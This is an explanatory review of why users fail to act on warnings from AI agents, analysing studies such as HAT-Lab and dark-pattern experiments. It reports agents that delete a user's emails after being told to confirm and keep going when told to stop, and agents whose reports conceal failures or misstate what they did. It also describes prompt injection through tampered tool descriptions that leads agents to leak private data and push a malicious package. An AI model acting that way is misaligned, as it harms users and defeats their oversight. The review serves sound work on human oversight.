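# Why users of AI assistants fail to act on signs of risk

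## Risk signals and the steps from seeing one to acting on it

Users of AI assistants often carry on with a task despite signs that the system may be wrong or about to do damage. These signs include warnings, requests for permission and results that look odd. In many cases the user also knows that such systems fail in general. Researchers in computer security, product safety and aviation encountered the same behavior long before AI assistants existed, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

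In an ordinary case, someone asks an AI assistant to arrange a work trip. It searches for flights, reads their calendar and drafts a message to the hotel. Before several of these actions, it shows a box with a short description and the buttons "Allow" and "Deny". The first five requests are harmless. At the sixth, the person presses "Allow" while still looking at the itinerary, and the assistant sends a scan of their passport to a booking site they had never mentioned. The welcome screen had warned that such assistants make mistakes, and the person knew this and would have told a colleague the same.

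It is easy to produce an experiment in which people approve AI agent actions that go beyond their requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the person had requested. One group could set standing rules beforehand ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. In that group, 148 of the excess actions went through, and participants had approved 133 of these when asked. The group set 140 rules at four per person, which implies 35 people and 245 attempted excess actions, so about 60% succeeded. We can't tell from the approval counts how many participants had read the requests, and some may have read them and wanted the action.

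An AI agent here means an AI assistant that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, such as editing files, sending email or booking travel. A language model plans a step, calls a tool, processes the result, updates its record of the task and repeats this until it reaches the goal. Unlike a chatbot, which gives its user text to read, an agent may send a message or charge a card. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the user must therefore get their own work done while also overseeing the system that does it.

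A risk signal is anything available to the user that indicates possible harm, whether or not anybody intended it as a warning. Protective behavior is an act that reduces the risk: verifying, refusing, stopping the agent, limiting its permissions or undoing its work. Feeling uneasy does not count. A person who reads a request, checks that it fits the task and then approves it has also behaved protectively.

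### How signals reach the user

Some signals are much harder to miss than others. *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (Cranor, 2008) places security messages on a scale from passive to active. Users can easily ignore a passive message, while an active one interrupts their task, and the most active ones require a response before users can continue.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of warning for AI agents, which fall at different points on that scale, in an experiment with 303 participants. The experiment also produced a list of six ways users fail. A static disclaimer appears once, at the start, like a cookie banner. A persistent reminder is a small icon with a caution beside every response, like the lock browsers show next to a web address. An interruptive alert appears when the agent's output looks suspicious and halts the work until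 the user acknowledges it.

A permission prompt halts the work because the action belongs to a class that needs consent, such as running a command or sending data, whether or not anything is wrong. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found this mechanism in 15 of 21 commercial and open-source agent systems. They describe a single coding task that can trigger dozens of prompts, enough to cause approval fatigue, in which users scrutinize prompts less as the number grows. Prompts also differ in how much they explain. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

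Even a clear prompt may concern something the user cannot see. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. The practitioners understood their agents mainly through what they could inspect, such as outputs, file changes and logs. They were much less sure about the agents' decisions and use of data behind the scenes.

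Stated uncertainty is the agent's own remark that it is unsure of something, for instance that it could not confirm whether a fare is refundable. Such a remark is useful, but its absence is weak evidence that the task went well because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, agents can produce reports that conceal failures.

The remaining kind of signal is an anomaly that nobody flags. In one scenario, Li and colleagues tampered with the description of a travel-booking tool so that the agent inflated a competitor's price and then recommended the favored vendor, with reasoning that looked sound. The inflated price was the only sign of trouble. Users may also fail to notice that they have stopped looking for anomalies. *Looks Fine to Me*, a 2026 study of oversight that began with 12 people's everyday use of AI, reports that these participants could describe paying less attention but might not recognize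 the lapse while it was happening.

### From noticing to acting

Warning researchers divide the path from a message to a safe act into stages to find where people drop out. The best-known version is the communication–human information processing model (C-HIP), which the psychologist Michael Wogalter developed for warnings in workplaces and on products. In *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace*, Conzola and Wogalter describe a source sending a message through a channel to a receiver, who must first turn their attention to it. Mayhorn and Wogalter's *Preface to the Special Issue* lists the receiver's stages from Wogalter's 2006 chapter in the *Handbook of Warnings*: attention switch, attention maintenance, comprehension and memory, beliefs and attitudes, motivation and, if nothing has blocked the process, behavior.

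Cranor adapted the model to computer security. She added capabilities, because systems sometimes require things that people cannot do, such as memorizing dozens of random passwords. She also added interference, because an attacker or a technical fault can stop a message from arriving. Her version also includes knowledge transfer, her term for recognizing that something learned earlier applies to the current situation.

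For the signals that users of AI agents receive, the two models reduce to five steps:

| What the user must do | Stage in C-HIP | Component in Cranor's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the signal | Attention switch and maintenance | Communication delivery |
| Understand it | Comprehension and memory | Communication processing |
| Judge that it applies here | Beliefs and attitudes | Attitudes and beliefs; knowledge transfer |
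| Weigh it against the cost of acting | Motivation | Motivation |
| Act by a means that works | Behavior | Capabilities; behavior |

People fail at each of these steps, and Cranor's worked example, the phishing warnings in 2008 browsers, includes failures at most of them. Internet Explorer's passive warning loaded a few seconds after the page, so a user who had already begun typing could dismiss it without seeing it. In a separate study of warning symbols in a browser toolbar, 25% of participants said they had not noticed the symbols, even though the experimenters had told them to look.

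Other users saw the warning but misread it. Some who had never heard of phishing thought it meant that a genuine website had a temporary fault, so they kept clicking the link. Non-programmers similarly lack the knowledge to interpret a permission prompt that displays a line of shell code.

General knowledge of risks tends not to be enough for the step of judging whether a signal applies to the current situation. A person can believe that agents make mistakes and still have no reason to think that this request is one of them. One participant in the browser research reasoned that the site could not be so bad because the warning offered a way to proceed. An "Allow" button can encourage the same inference. Cranor adds that experts, who understand warnings better, may also second-guess them and wrongly conclude that the danger is small.

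Acting on a sign of risk also takes time and effort. Cranor argues that users will tend to ignore the message if they mind a delay more than the risk. In the travel case, checking the agent's price means opening the airline's site and repeating part of the search the user had handed over to the agent.

The last step was easy in the browser research, where everyone who understood the warning and decided to heed it managed to do so, because they only had to close a window. With an agent, it can be the hardest step. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and did not stop when told to. The researcher had noticed the problem, understood it and tried to intervene, and lacked only a working control. Cranor borrows two terms from the designer Don Norman for these problems. The gulf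 of execution is the difficulty of finding a way to do what you want in the system. The gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of telling afterwards whether it worked, as when a user withdraws an agent's access to email and cannot see what it has already sent.

### Why moderate losses add up

Suppose that 1,000 users receive a signal and that 80% of those who reach each step get past it. Then 800 notice the signal, 640 understand it, 512 judge that it applies, 410 decide that acting is worth the trouble and 328 do something effective. That is about 33% of users (0.8⁵), although each step stops only 20% of those who reach it. If everyone got past any one of the steps, the share would rise only to 41%.

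Some steps may lose more users than others. If only 20% of users notice the signal and 80% of those remaining pass each later step, 8% end up protected. Wording that everybody understands would raise that to 10%, while a display that 80% of people notice would bring it back to 33%. So a designer needs to know where users drop out before choosing a remedy.

These numbers are invented, and multiplying them is valid only if each percentage is a share of the people who completed the previous step. If separate studies, each with a different sample, found that 80% of users can complete each step, the share who can complete all five could be anywhere from zero to 80%. It would be 80% if the same people succeeded every time, and zero if a different fifth of users failed at each step.

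Researchers cannot tell from the outcome alone which step failed. A log records the same click from someone who never read the prompt, someone who misread it and someone who read it and accepted the risk. *Looks Fine to Me* describes one way around this. Its second study recorded gaze and physiological signals, alongside interaction logs, from 36 people while they worked with correct, silently flawed and visibly failing output from a coding agent.

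Cranor warns against taking the sequence too literally. She offers the framework as a kind of checklist, and people may skip or repeat steps. An odd price, for example, might send a user back to a disclaimer they had ignored. The framework also starts from a message that somebody sent, so it doesn't easily fit an anomaly that nothing has flagged. Cranor addresses this by treating an expert's own resolution, such as always inspecting the links in an email before clicking, as a communication to oneself. That works for people who have formed such a habit, but nothing starts the process for everyone else. Cranor holds that in such cases the missing communication is probably at least part of the cause.

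### Relying on automation and delegating to an agent

Two older concepts describe how people's attention changes when a machine does most of the work. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output without adequate independent scrutiny. It leads to errors of commission, where a person acts on bad advice, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system did not point it out. Complacency is monitoring an automated system less closely. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that they overlap and that attention is central to each. Complacency arises when a person's other tasks compete with the automated one for attention, as they normally do when someone delegates work to get on with something else.

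Their review found both effects in novices and experts. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. The review predates AI agents by more than a decade and covered narrower decision aids and monitoring tools, so it does not settle what training could do for users of agents. It is still evidence against explaining the passport case by the user's inexperience. Mitchell and colleagues argue that both tendencies carry over to agents, whose users have to follow many intermediate steps in quick succession.

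Agents also differ from the usual subjects of security advice, such as suspicious emails, in that the user has chosen them. The recipient of an uninvited email has been taught to wonder about the sender, whereas the user of an agent has given it a task and is waiting for the result. Li and colleagues describe this as a move from "Is this safe?" to "Is this done?", with the user behaving like a manager who has delegated a job and no longer like a gatekeeper who inspects what comes in. If an attacker has planted instructions in a document that the agent reads, the deception reaches the user through a helper they trust. Before the tasks began, 97.0% of the participants reported at least moderate trust in AI to do tasks correctly, though 75.9% also said they often check its output.

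This contrast is an argument that the experiment did not test, since no group faced phishing emails for comparison. The practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues studied consider safety at least some of the time. They said they weigh an action's scope and risk and whether it fits the task, and that they are more reluctant to grant access to sensitive data or permission for destructive actions. But they are software professionals describing their own habits, and Yan's participants, who had no such background, approved most of the excess actions that went through.

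Delegation also changes what happens when the user does nothing. Someone who ignores a phishing email is safe, and in the browser research, even confused users who kept clicking the link never reached the fraudulent site. An agent that is already running and needs no further approval continues while its user is confused, distracted or undecided, so the user has to intervene to prevent harm.

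## The experiment that produced the six failure modes

Li and colleagues built HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory) to test whether users would notice an AI agent doing harm. On this platform, people give everyday and professional tasks to a working agent. In every scenario, the researchers had tampered with the agent or with something it read, without the participants' knowledge. Participants completed their tasks and answered questions, including whether anything had seemed unusual. Few said yes, and the researchers proposed the six failure modes to explain why.

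### Nine tasks and a compromised agent

Participants played a role, such as a project manager choosing the best job candidate, and worked with simulated inboxes and downloadable documents. Each scenario had its own fault:

| Task | What the compromised agent did |
|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Used the German spelling of "University" in an English letter |
| Choose the best job candidate | Favored one candidate on the basis of inflated qualifications |
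| Compare transport options | Added $10 to the price of one company's ride |
| Write a medical report | Overstated a depression score, so that the patient appeared to be at high risk |
| Suggest a software library | Recommended a malicious package with a misleading name |
| Assess a candidate's code | Misjudged its quality and security |
| Answer a question with sources | Stopped searching the web and invented citations |
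| Book a health appointment, then a flight | Copied details of heart surgery into the flight booking |
| Review and answer email | Sent private details to a stranger and deleted the messages |

Some of these faults were much easier to see than others. Anyone reading the cover letter could see the odd spelling, whereas someone comparing fares had to find out what the other company really charged. Li and colleagues do not report how many of the faults a careful person could have found with the materials they had. A low rate of noticing may therefore be due to faults that were hard to find as well as to inattentive users.

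Each person did three scenarios in a session of about 40 minutes. The medical and coding scenarios formed one set, which went to people with a relevant background, so differences between scenarios may partly be differences between people. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. The tampering worked 98.9% of the time in test runs with that model, so perhaps ten of the 909 tasks contained no fault. Li and colleagues also found that six models gave similar output on untampered tasks, and inferred that the results reflect human factors more than the choice of model. That is plausible, but no participant worked with another model.

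The researchers recruited 329 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. They excluded 26, including nine who finished in under 20 minutes and ten who gave poor or copied answers. Removing the fastest participants probably raised the share who noticed signs of risk, if it had any effect. Of the 303 who remained, 89.1% had at least a bachelor's degree, 39.3% worked in IT or a technical job and 51.2% used language models every day. Inexperience with AI is therefore a poor explanation for the results.

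Participants may have been less watchful than they would be at home, because the tutorial encouraged a task-oriented mindset to hide the experiment's purpose and because none of their own money or private data was at risk. Although 78.6% rated the tasks realistic or very realistic, the inbox they worked with was not their own.

Every participant also saw one of the three warnings described earlier (a static disclaimer, a persistent reminder or an interruptive alert), so the experiment had no group without a warning.

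It is unclear when participants were asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. Li and colleagues say that participants answered after completing all their tasks, but they also list the rate of noticing among the measures taken during the task. The timing matters because the cover letter questionnaire then reveals that one letter contained manipulated content and asks how serious that is. If participants filled in a questionnaire after each task, they started their second and third tasks knowing that an agent could be compromised. If they answered everything at the end, they had to recall small oddities from two tasks earlier.

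### How many people noticed

With only the static disclaimer, participants answered "yes" or "unsure" in 8.6% of completed tasks when asked whether anything had seemed unusual. This share is the risk perception rate. In 2.7% of tasks, the participant also described the manipulation correctly. The risk perception rate was 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert.

Li and colleagues write that 8.6% of participants noticed, but the figure fits their data only as a share of tasks. Their tables list 183 people in the disclaimer group and 60 in each of the other two. Each person did three tasks, so the groups completed 549, 180 and 180 tasks, and the reported rates imply 47, 36 and 45 detections. The total is 128 of 909 tasks, or 14.1%, which matches the overall rate they report. Their separate rates for technical professionals and for everyone else lead to the same counts.

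The text of the paper gives different group sizes (101, 103 and 99) and presents them as the balanced result of random assignment. With those sizes, the same rates would produce an overall figure of about 17.8%, so the tables are more likely to be right. But then the researchers can't have assigned people to the three groups with equal odds, because chance would practically never put 183 of 303 people into one group. If they recruited one group later than another, for example, some of the difference between the warnings could come from differences between the people in each group.

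The result is better when counted by person. Across the three groups, 85 of the 303 participants (28.1%) noticed something at least once. Li and colleagues do not give this figure for the disclaimer group alone. Its 47 detections could have come from anywhere between 16 and 47 people, or 8.7% to 25.7% of the group.

The 2.7% is about 15 tasks. Li and colleagues call it a perception rate in two passages, but in their conclusion they describe it as the share who correctly identified the deception, which fits their definitions better. To count, a participant had to describe the mechanism behind the attack. Users can protect themselves without meeting this standard, since a traveler who thinks a fare looks wrong can check it without knowing how anyone altered it.

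The experiment also measured little beyond whether participants noticed signs of risk. HAT-Lab logged what participants typed and clicked, but Li and colleagues do not report how many of those who noticed something went on to verify, correct or reject the agent's work. Their results are therefore mainly about noticing, the first of the five steps from a signal to a protective act.

### What a "yes" is worth

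Every scenario contained a fault, so the experiment could not measure how often people would have answered "yes" or "unsure" about an agent that was working properly. Some surely would have, because language models make ordinary mistakes and asking people about anything unusual prompts them to think of something.

Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) measured this for a nearly identical question in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view while concentrating on something else. The researchers gave 25,000 people a demanding visual task. An unexpected object appeared during the task for most of them, but some experiments included people who were shown no such object. In one experiment, 71% of those shown the object said they had noticed something unusual, as did 7.2% of those not shown it.

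The 7.2% is a false alarm rate. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyze such answers, combines it with the hit rate to separate two things: how well people can tell a fault from its absence, and how willing they are to say yes. The measure of the first is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of "yes" answers when the fault is present and F the share when it is absent. The function z converts a share into the matching point on a normal curve, in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means that people cannot tell the two cases apart.

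If HAT-Lab participants had also raised false alarms 7.2% of the time, their hit rate of 8.6% would give a d′ of about 0.1, meaning they could barely distinguish a compromised agent from a sound one. With a false alarm rate of 1%, d′ would be nearly 1. The figures from the visual experiment give a d′ of about 2. Nobody knows which case describes HAT-Lab, and a rate from a visual task may not carry over to office work with an agent. Counting "unsure" as a yes makes false alarms more likely.

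The rates for single scenarios weakly support the more pessimistic reading. Under the static disclaimer, 6.3% of participants reported something unusual about the cover letter, where the odd spelling was visible, compared with 9.3% for the email task, where the agent had deleted the evidence. With about 60 people per scenario, the difference is only one or two answers. But if people had mostly been reporting the planted fault, the rate should have been clearly higher for the cover letter.

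People also tend to make the opposite error, denying that they noticed things they have partly seen. In the first experiment by Nartker and colleagues, 28.6% of participants shown an extra line said they had noticed nothing. When asked which side the line had been on, 63.6% of these people answered correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers suggest that people may doubt whether what they saw counts as unusual, or may worry that a "yes" will suggest they neglected their task. HAT-Lab participants, who were paid to complete tasks, had the same reasons to hold back. The share who registered something odd could therefore be above 8.6%, even if some of the reported detections were false alarms.

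An experiment can avoid most of this uncertainty by including cases with nothing wrong. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018) showed people 40 emails and counted both the genuine ones participants misjudged and the fraudulent ones they missed. Participants separately answered whether each email seemed malicious and what they would do with it, which distinguishes people who miss a threat from people who see it and carry on anyway. The coding experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* also included tasks in which the agent's code was correct.

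### Confidence and skepticism

Before the tasks, 75.3% of participants felt confident that they could spot problems in AI output. Li and colleagues contrast this confidence, and the participants' high initial trust in AI, with how rarely they noticed problems, and call the result an "Illusion of Preparedness". The comparison is a little unfair because the survey asked about potential issues such as errors and unexpected behavior, and someone can be good at catching ordinary errors and still miss deliberate, hidden tampering. But the mismatch also appeared outside HAT-Lab, in *Looks Fine to Me*, where participants were often highly confident while missing defects in code that looked fine.

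Confidence also did not predict who would notice. The more confident participants reported something unusual in 55 of 684 tasks (8.04%) and the less confident in 20 of 225 (8.89%). (The text of the paper swaps the two percentages.) Because there were so few detections, a true difference of about three percentage points in favor of the confident, or five in favor of the others, is possible by a rough calculation. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to performance on such tasks, although the two may be weakly related.

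The two counts add up to 75 detections, whereas the tables discussed above imply 128. Every comparison in this part of the analysis, including those by age and education, also totals 75. The researchers may have left out the "unsure" answers here, or counted only correct descriptions of the attack. They do not explain the difference, so these rates should not be compared directly with the 14.1%.

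Li and colleagues argue that a "Security Mindset", a default habit of questioning what the agent does, may protect people where confidence does not. Participants who noticed something had reported lower trust in AI beforehand than those who noticed nothing (3.68 against 3.96 on a five-point scale) and slightly more checking of its output (4.31 against 4.06). They were also more likely to know of earlier problems with AI (81% against 65%).

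The statistics behind these differences vary within the paper. A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if no real difference exists, and researchers usually treat values below .05 as significant.

| Difference between those who noticed and those who did not | p-value in the text | p-value in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | .021 | .007 |
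| Checking AI output | .045 | .054 |
| Earlier problems with AI | below .001 | .007 |

The difference in checking is therefore significant in one place but not in the other. More seriously, a second analysis in the same paper found that neither initial trust nor initial checking made a difference. Participants with low trust noticed something in 8.21% of tasks, and those with high trust in 8.33%. Li and colleagues report a p-value of .3467 for this comparison, but Fisher's exact test, the method they name, should return a value close to 1 for rates this similar.

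Knowledge of earlier problems with AI was the only factor that mattered in both analyses. In the second, participants who knew or were unsure of such problems noticed something in 9.52% of tasks, against 5.04% for everyone else. The survey question also covered problems that people had only heard about, so this is not clear evidence that people learn from their own bad experiences. The participants who knew or were unsure of problems were also slightly less confident than the others (3.96 against 4.11, p = .024), which contradicts Li and colleagues' description of them as "just as overconfident".

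The largest differences involve ratings that participants gave after a task. When they had little trust in the agent's output, they reported something unusual 23.19% of the time, compared with 7.02% when they had more. When the output did not match their expectations, they did so 24.29% of the time, compared with 6.91% when it did. Li and colleagues treat distrust and attention to inconsistency as causes of noticing. But noticing could just as well be the cause, since someone who has found an invented citation will trust the answer less and rate it as less consistent with what they expected. Participants gave the ratings after seeing the output, so the ratings can't be used to tell which came first.

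In the 336 tasks where participants chose "personal judgment" as what they had mainly relied on to evaluate the agent's work, they reported something unusual more often than in other tasks, but still in only 19.6% of cases. Li and colleagues compare this with 14.1% for all tasks, a figure that includes these 336. The rate for the other 573 tasks is 10.8%, so the gap is wider than the one they report. The same difficulty applies here, though, since participants may have named their own judgment because they had spotted something.

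Research on fraudulent email suggests that a skeptical habit may give users of AI agents a small advantage. In *Email fraud*, a 2019 study, participants made the right decision about 68% of emails on average. People who scored higher on cognitive reflection, the tendency to stop and question an intuitive answer, were modestly better at telling genuine emails from fraudulent ones. Sensation seeking was the other modest predictor, and personality measures had no systematic link to performance. The HAT-Lab results are too unclear to show that skepticism gives a larger advantage.

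### The six failure modes and the evidence for them

Li and colleagues drew the six failure modes from what participants wrote about their experience. The last column of the table shows where each one falls in the five-step sequence from a signal to a protective act. Li and colleagues did not use this sequence.

| Failure mode | What the user does | What a participant wrote, in summary | Step that fails |
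|---|---|---|---|
| Task-focused tunneling | Attends so closely to the task that a risk signal goes unnoticed | Saw no alerts because they were busy solving problems | Notice |
| Partial verification | Checks a little of the agent's work and trusts the rest on that basis | Checked the first few results and trusted the bot once they matched | Act by a means that works |
| Utility override | Accepts a recognized risk because the agent is useful | Had security concerns but saw how much manual work agents could save | Weigh the signal against the cost of acting |
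| Transparency preference | Reads a warning as a sign that the system is trustworthy | Felt better informed, more cautious and safer overall because of the warning | Understand |
| Algorithmic adherence | Assumes that an agent which performs well is also safe, and defers to it | Called AI effective and able to do the rest without a human | Judge that the signal applies |
| Vigilance degradation | Checks less as good experiences accumulate | Used to think AI needed double or triple checking, but found this agent fine | Notice, less and less often |

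Some of these placements are debatable. Partial verification, for instance, is a protective act that covers too little, but it also keeps the user from noticing problems in the part they skipped. None of the six failure modes describes a user who tries to stop an agent and fails, as the safety researcher whose inbox was disappearing did. HAT-Lab was not designed to produce that kind of failure.

The evidence for the list is thin. Li and colleagues illustrate each mode with a quotation or two but do not report how many participants gave similar answers. They provide no codebook (a set of definitions for sorting answers into categories) and no measure of whether two people sorting the answers independently would agree. Participants reported nothing unusual in 781 tasks. Tunneling or partial verification could account for most of these, or the fault could have been too hard to find.

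Other researchers have reported this kind of material in more detail. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) includes a table of the ways scientists check AI-written code, with a definition, a count and a sample answer for each. The most common was running the code to see whether it worked (267 people, or 52.8%), while 98 people (19.4%) said they had read the code. The counts let readers tell a widespread habit from a single striking remark. For the interviews in *Looks Fine to Me*, one author coded everything and a second reviewed the result. This is a weaker safeguard than independent coding, but readers still know where the categories came from.

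Several of the HAT-Lab quotations would also fit a different mode. The participant who used to double or triple check is the example of vigilance degradation, but could also have decided that an agent that performs well must be safe, which is algorithmic adherence. The participant quoted for utility override mentions security concerns in general, which does not show that they recognized a risk in one of the tasks and accepted it, as the definition requires. Li and colleagues also claim that the modes reinforce one another in a predictable order, and support this with similar quotations.

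Another problem with asking people why they missed a fault is that they had no chance to observe what kept them from noticing it, and can only work out a likely reason afterwards. People might naturally say "I was focused on the task" whether or not that was the cause. To test that explanation, researchers would have to vary how absorbing the task is while keeping the fault the same, and see whether people noticed the fault more or less often.

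## Attention absorbed by the task

The simplest explanation for a missed warning is task-focused tunneling, in which the user is too busy with the task to notice the warning. Researchers in other fields have tested this idea by making a task harder while leaving the signal unchanged, but they studied surgeons and people watching videos, not users of AI agents.

### How a goal narrows attention

People's goals largely determine what they look for. A traveler who asks an AI assistant for a cheap flight looks for the fare and departure time in the reply. A line about which companies received their passport details doesn't help them choose a flight, so they may never take it in, even though it is on the screen.

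Simons and Chabris (1999) gave the best-known demonstration of inattentional blindness in *Gorillas in our midst*. They asked people to watch a video of two teams passing basketballs and count one team's passes. In one version, someone in a gorilla suit walked into the game, stopped to thump their chest and left after nine seconds. About half of the viewers did not notice. eCampusOntario's *Failures of Awareness* explains that people who counted passes by the team in black were more likely to see the gorilla than people who counted for the team in white, because the gorilla's color was closer to what they were looking for.

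Attention given to the task is unavailable for anything else. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which surgeons and surgical residents watched a video of an operation. A swab lay at the edge of the picture and a suture in the center, and nobody had mentioned either. Among the 39 participants who had to count the movements of two instruments, 3 noticed the swab, compared with 16 of the 34 who simply watched. About 90% of each group noticed the suture.

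A small caution icon beside an agent's response is more like the swab than the suture, but those two objects differed in more than their position. Simons and Chabris found that an unexpected object's distance from the players people were watching did not seem to affect whether they noticed it. Moving a notice closer to the agent's answer may therefore do little by itself to make users see it.

Practice at a task can help people notice other things while doing it. In an earlier version of the basketball experiment, a woman with an open umbrella crossed the screen while viewers were counting, and 6 of 28 (21%) reported her. Among viewers who had first practiced the counting twice, 48% did. Everyone who watched without counting saw her.

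People can even look straight at something without noticing it. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancer. The last set contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, though eye tracking showed that more than half of those twenty had looked directly at it. In a press release from Brigham and Women's Hospital, Wolfe attributed this to the radiologists looking for nodules, not gorillas. Similarly, gaze recordings of people supervising an agent show where they looked but are weaker evidence of what they noticed.

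Experts miss medically important findings as well as irrelevant images such as a gorilla in a lung scan. Hults and colleagues report that when 50 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, 33 failed to report a large breast mass and 15 failed to report swollen lymph nodes.

Hults and colleagues reserve the term inattentional blindness for objects that are entirely unexpected and irrelevant to the assigned task. Most faults in HAT-Lab do not meet that definition, because judging the agent's output was part of the job. The distinction matters because attention tests help predict who will catch a rare problem that people know may occur, but a review of 74 samples found little sign that they predict who will notice something wholly unexpected. Choosing more attentive people to supervise agents may therefore help catch familiar faults but do little to catch new ones.

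### Failing to see a signal and dismissing it

People who never notice a signal need one that is harder to miss, but those who see it and decide it doesn't matter need a reason to take it seriously, which a larger version of the same message doesn't provide.

Li and colleagues report that only 24% of participants confirmed noticing the opening disclaimer, and attribute this to tunneling. But the disclaimer appeared at the start of the experiment, before participants had a task to absorb them. They may have been impatient to begin, closed it out of habit as many people do with cookie banners, or read it and forgotten it.

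People who fail to report a signal when asked later may have seen it and forgotten it. Simons and Chabris discuss this possibility for the umbrella video, where viewers might have forgotten the woman immediately after seeing her. Other researchers had tested this by stopping the video as soon as she left the screen. If viewers were forgetting her, more of them should have reported her when asked sooner, but only 33% did, compared with 35% when the video ran to the end. This is good evidence against forgetting over a delay of perhaps half a minute, but a participant in a 40-minute HAT-Lab session could easily have forgotten a routine notice from the beginning.

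The wording of the question also matters. In another experiment that Hults and colleagues review, 32 surgeons and trainees steered a small camera through a model of a head that contained a stray screw and a misplaced optic nerve. Four said they had noticed anything unusual. When the researchers asked about specific findings, 13 reported at least one of the two, though some of the extra reports may have been false alarms. The sample questionnaires that Li and colleagues print do not include the question behind the 24%, so it is hard to know whether its wording might have raised or lowered that figure.

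Li and colleagues' other main evidence is the participant who "didn't notice any risk alerts" because they were "more focused on solving problems". The researchers do not say which warning this person received. The remark is most convincing as evidence of tunneling if the person received the persistent reminder, because the static disclaimer showed no alerts during the tasks and the interruptive alert stopped the work.

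Participants' stress ratings do not support tunneling either. People who felt little stress during a task reported something unusual 8.35% of the time, compared with 8.15% for people who felt more. Stress is only a rough measure of how much attention a task demands, since people can be absorbed in something they find easy or pleasant. Still, if demanding tasks were the main reason people missed the faults, the two rates would probably differ more.

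### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Watching the agent can itself become the task that absorbs a person's attention. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* using dark patterns, which are interface designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that consents to data sharing. The researchers built 16 websites for shopping, social media and video, each with a different dark pattern.

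Twenty-two people, who did not know what the study was about, each used eight of the sites themselves. On the other eight, they watched recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites by clicking and typing. They could pause the recording, approve by letting it continue, or disagree by skipping the task.

Averaged over the 16 designs tested by Tang and colleagues, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising. The paper's table shows an improvement with supervision in ten tasks, no change in four and a worse result in two, although its text reports an improvement in 14 of the 16.

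This may be largely due to the agent. In an earlier test without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. The table below separates these cases. Each design's percentage comes from only about 11 people.

| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Bad defaults | 33% | 80% |
| Trick questions | 46% | 82% |
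| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Forced registration | 40% | 25% |
| Hidden information | 20% | 33% |
| Average of the 11 that Operator had avoided by itself | 90% | 98% |

In the last row, a supervisor could get a good result by doing nothing, so the first five rows are better evidence about human oversight. On average, people avoided these designs 54% of the time when supervising and 33% when working alone. Part of that gain may come from how easy it was to stop, since participants lost nothing by doing so. They often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. Someone who needs a hotel room tonight has more reason to let the agent continue.

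People avoided more of the manipulation when supervising, but they did not notice more of it. In 66% of supervised tasks and 59% of the tasks they did themselves, they said they had not noticed a dark pattern. With 176 tasks in each condition, the gap is about 12 answers and could easily be due to chance.

In the interviews, four participants said they had looked only at the product the agent chose and had overlooked manipulative claims about the other products. Another said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." One person accepted the agent's choice of trash bags, then went back to the website and realized that the bags might be too small.

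Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunneling. The recordings also contributed to it, because viewers could not open a tab that the agent had left closed. Eight participants said they switched between the video and the agent's written plan, and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made its choices. Participants missed some signals because they were looking elsewhere, and others because the display gave them little chance to notice.

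In the tasks that people did themselves, there were clear cases where they missed a signal and others where they saw it but dismissed it. One participant skimmed a page for anything that "jumps out" about data collection and found nothing, though the information was there. Another saw the demand to register an account and accepted it because some websites require one. A more prominent notice could have helped the first participant, but the second needed to know that registration was optional.

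People were better at catching manipulation when it conflicted with their goal. When a website slipped an extra item into the shopping cart, 70% of those working alone noticed and corrected it. They had set out to buy one item, so a cart containing two was obviously wrong. For the same reason, a user who asks an agent to book one hotel room will probably notice if it books two, but could miss that it has shared their phone number.

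In all these supervised tasks, watching the agent was the participants' only job. Many users would rather do something else while it works. In the first of three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology firm had an agent work on three tasks at once. Eight said they would like to leave such a system running and return later to review its work. When asked to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, the agent gave a wrong answer in 10 of 12 completed attempts. It also made a mistake in one of nine completed attempts to put a pizza in an online cart. Its log recorded that it had added three items, and the participant believed this although the cart held only two.

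The study had no group that ran one task at a time, so it cannot show how many of these errors came from divided attention. The aquarium question was harder for the agent. One participant who noticed an error in another task considered it acceptable, so inattention does not explain all of the bad results.

### When ignoring a notice is reasonable

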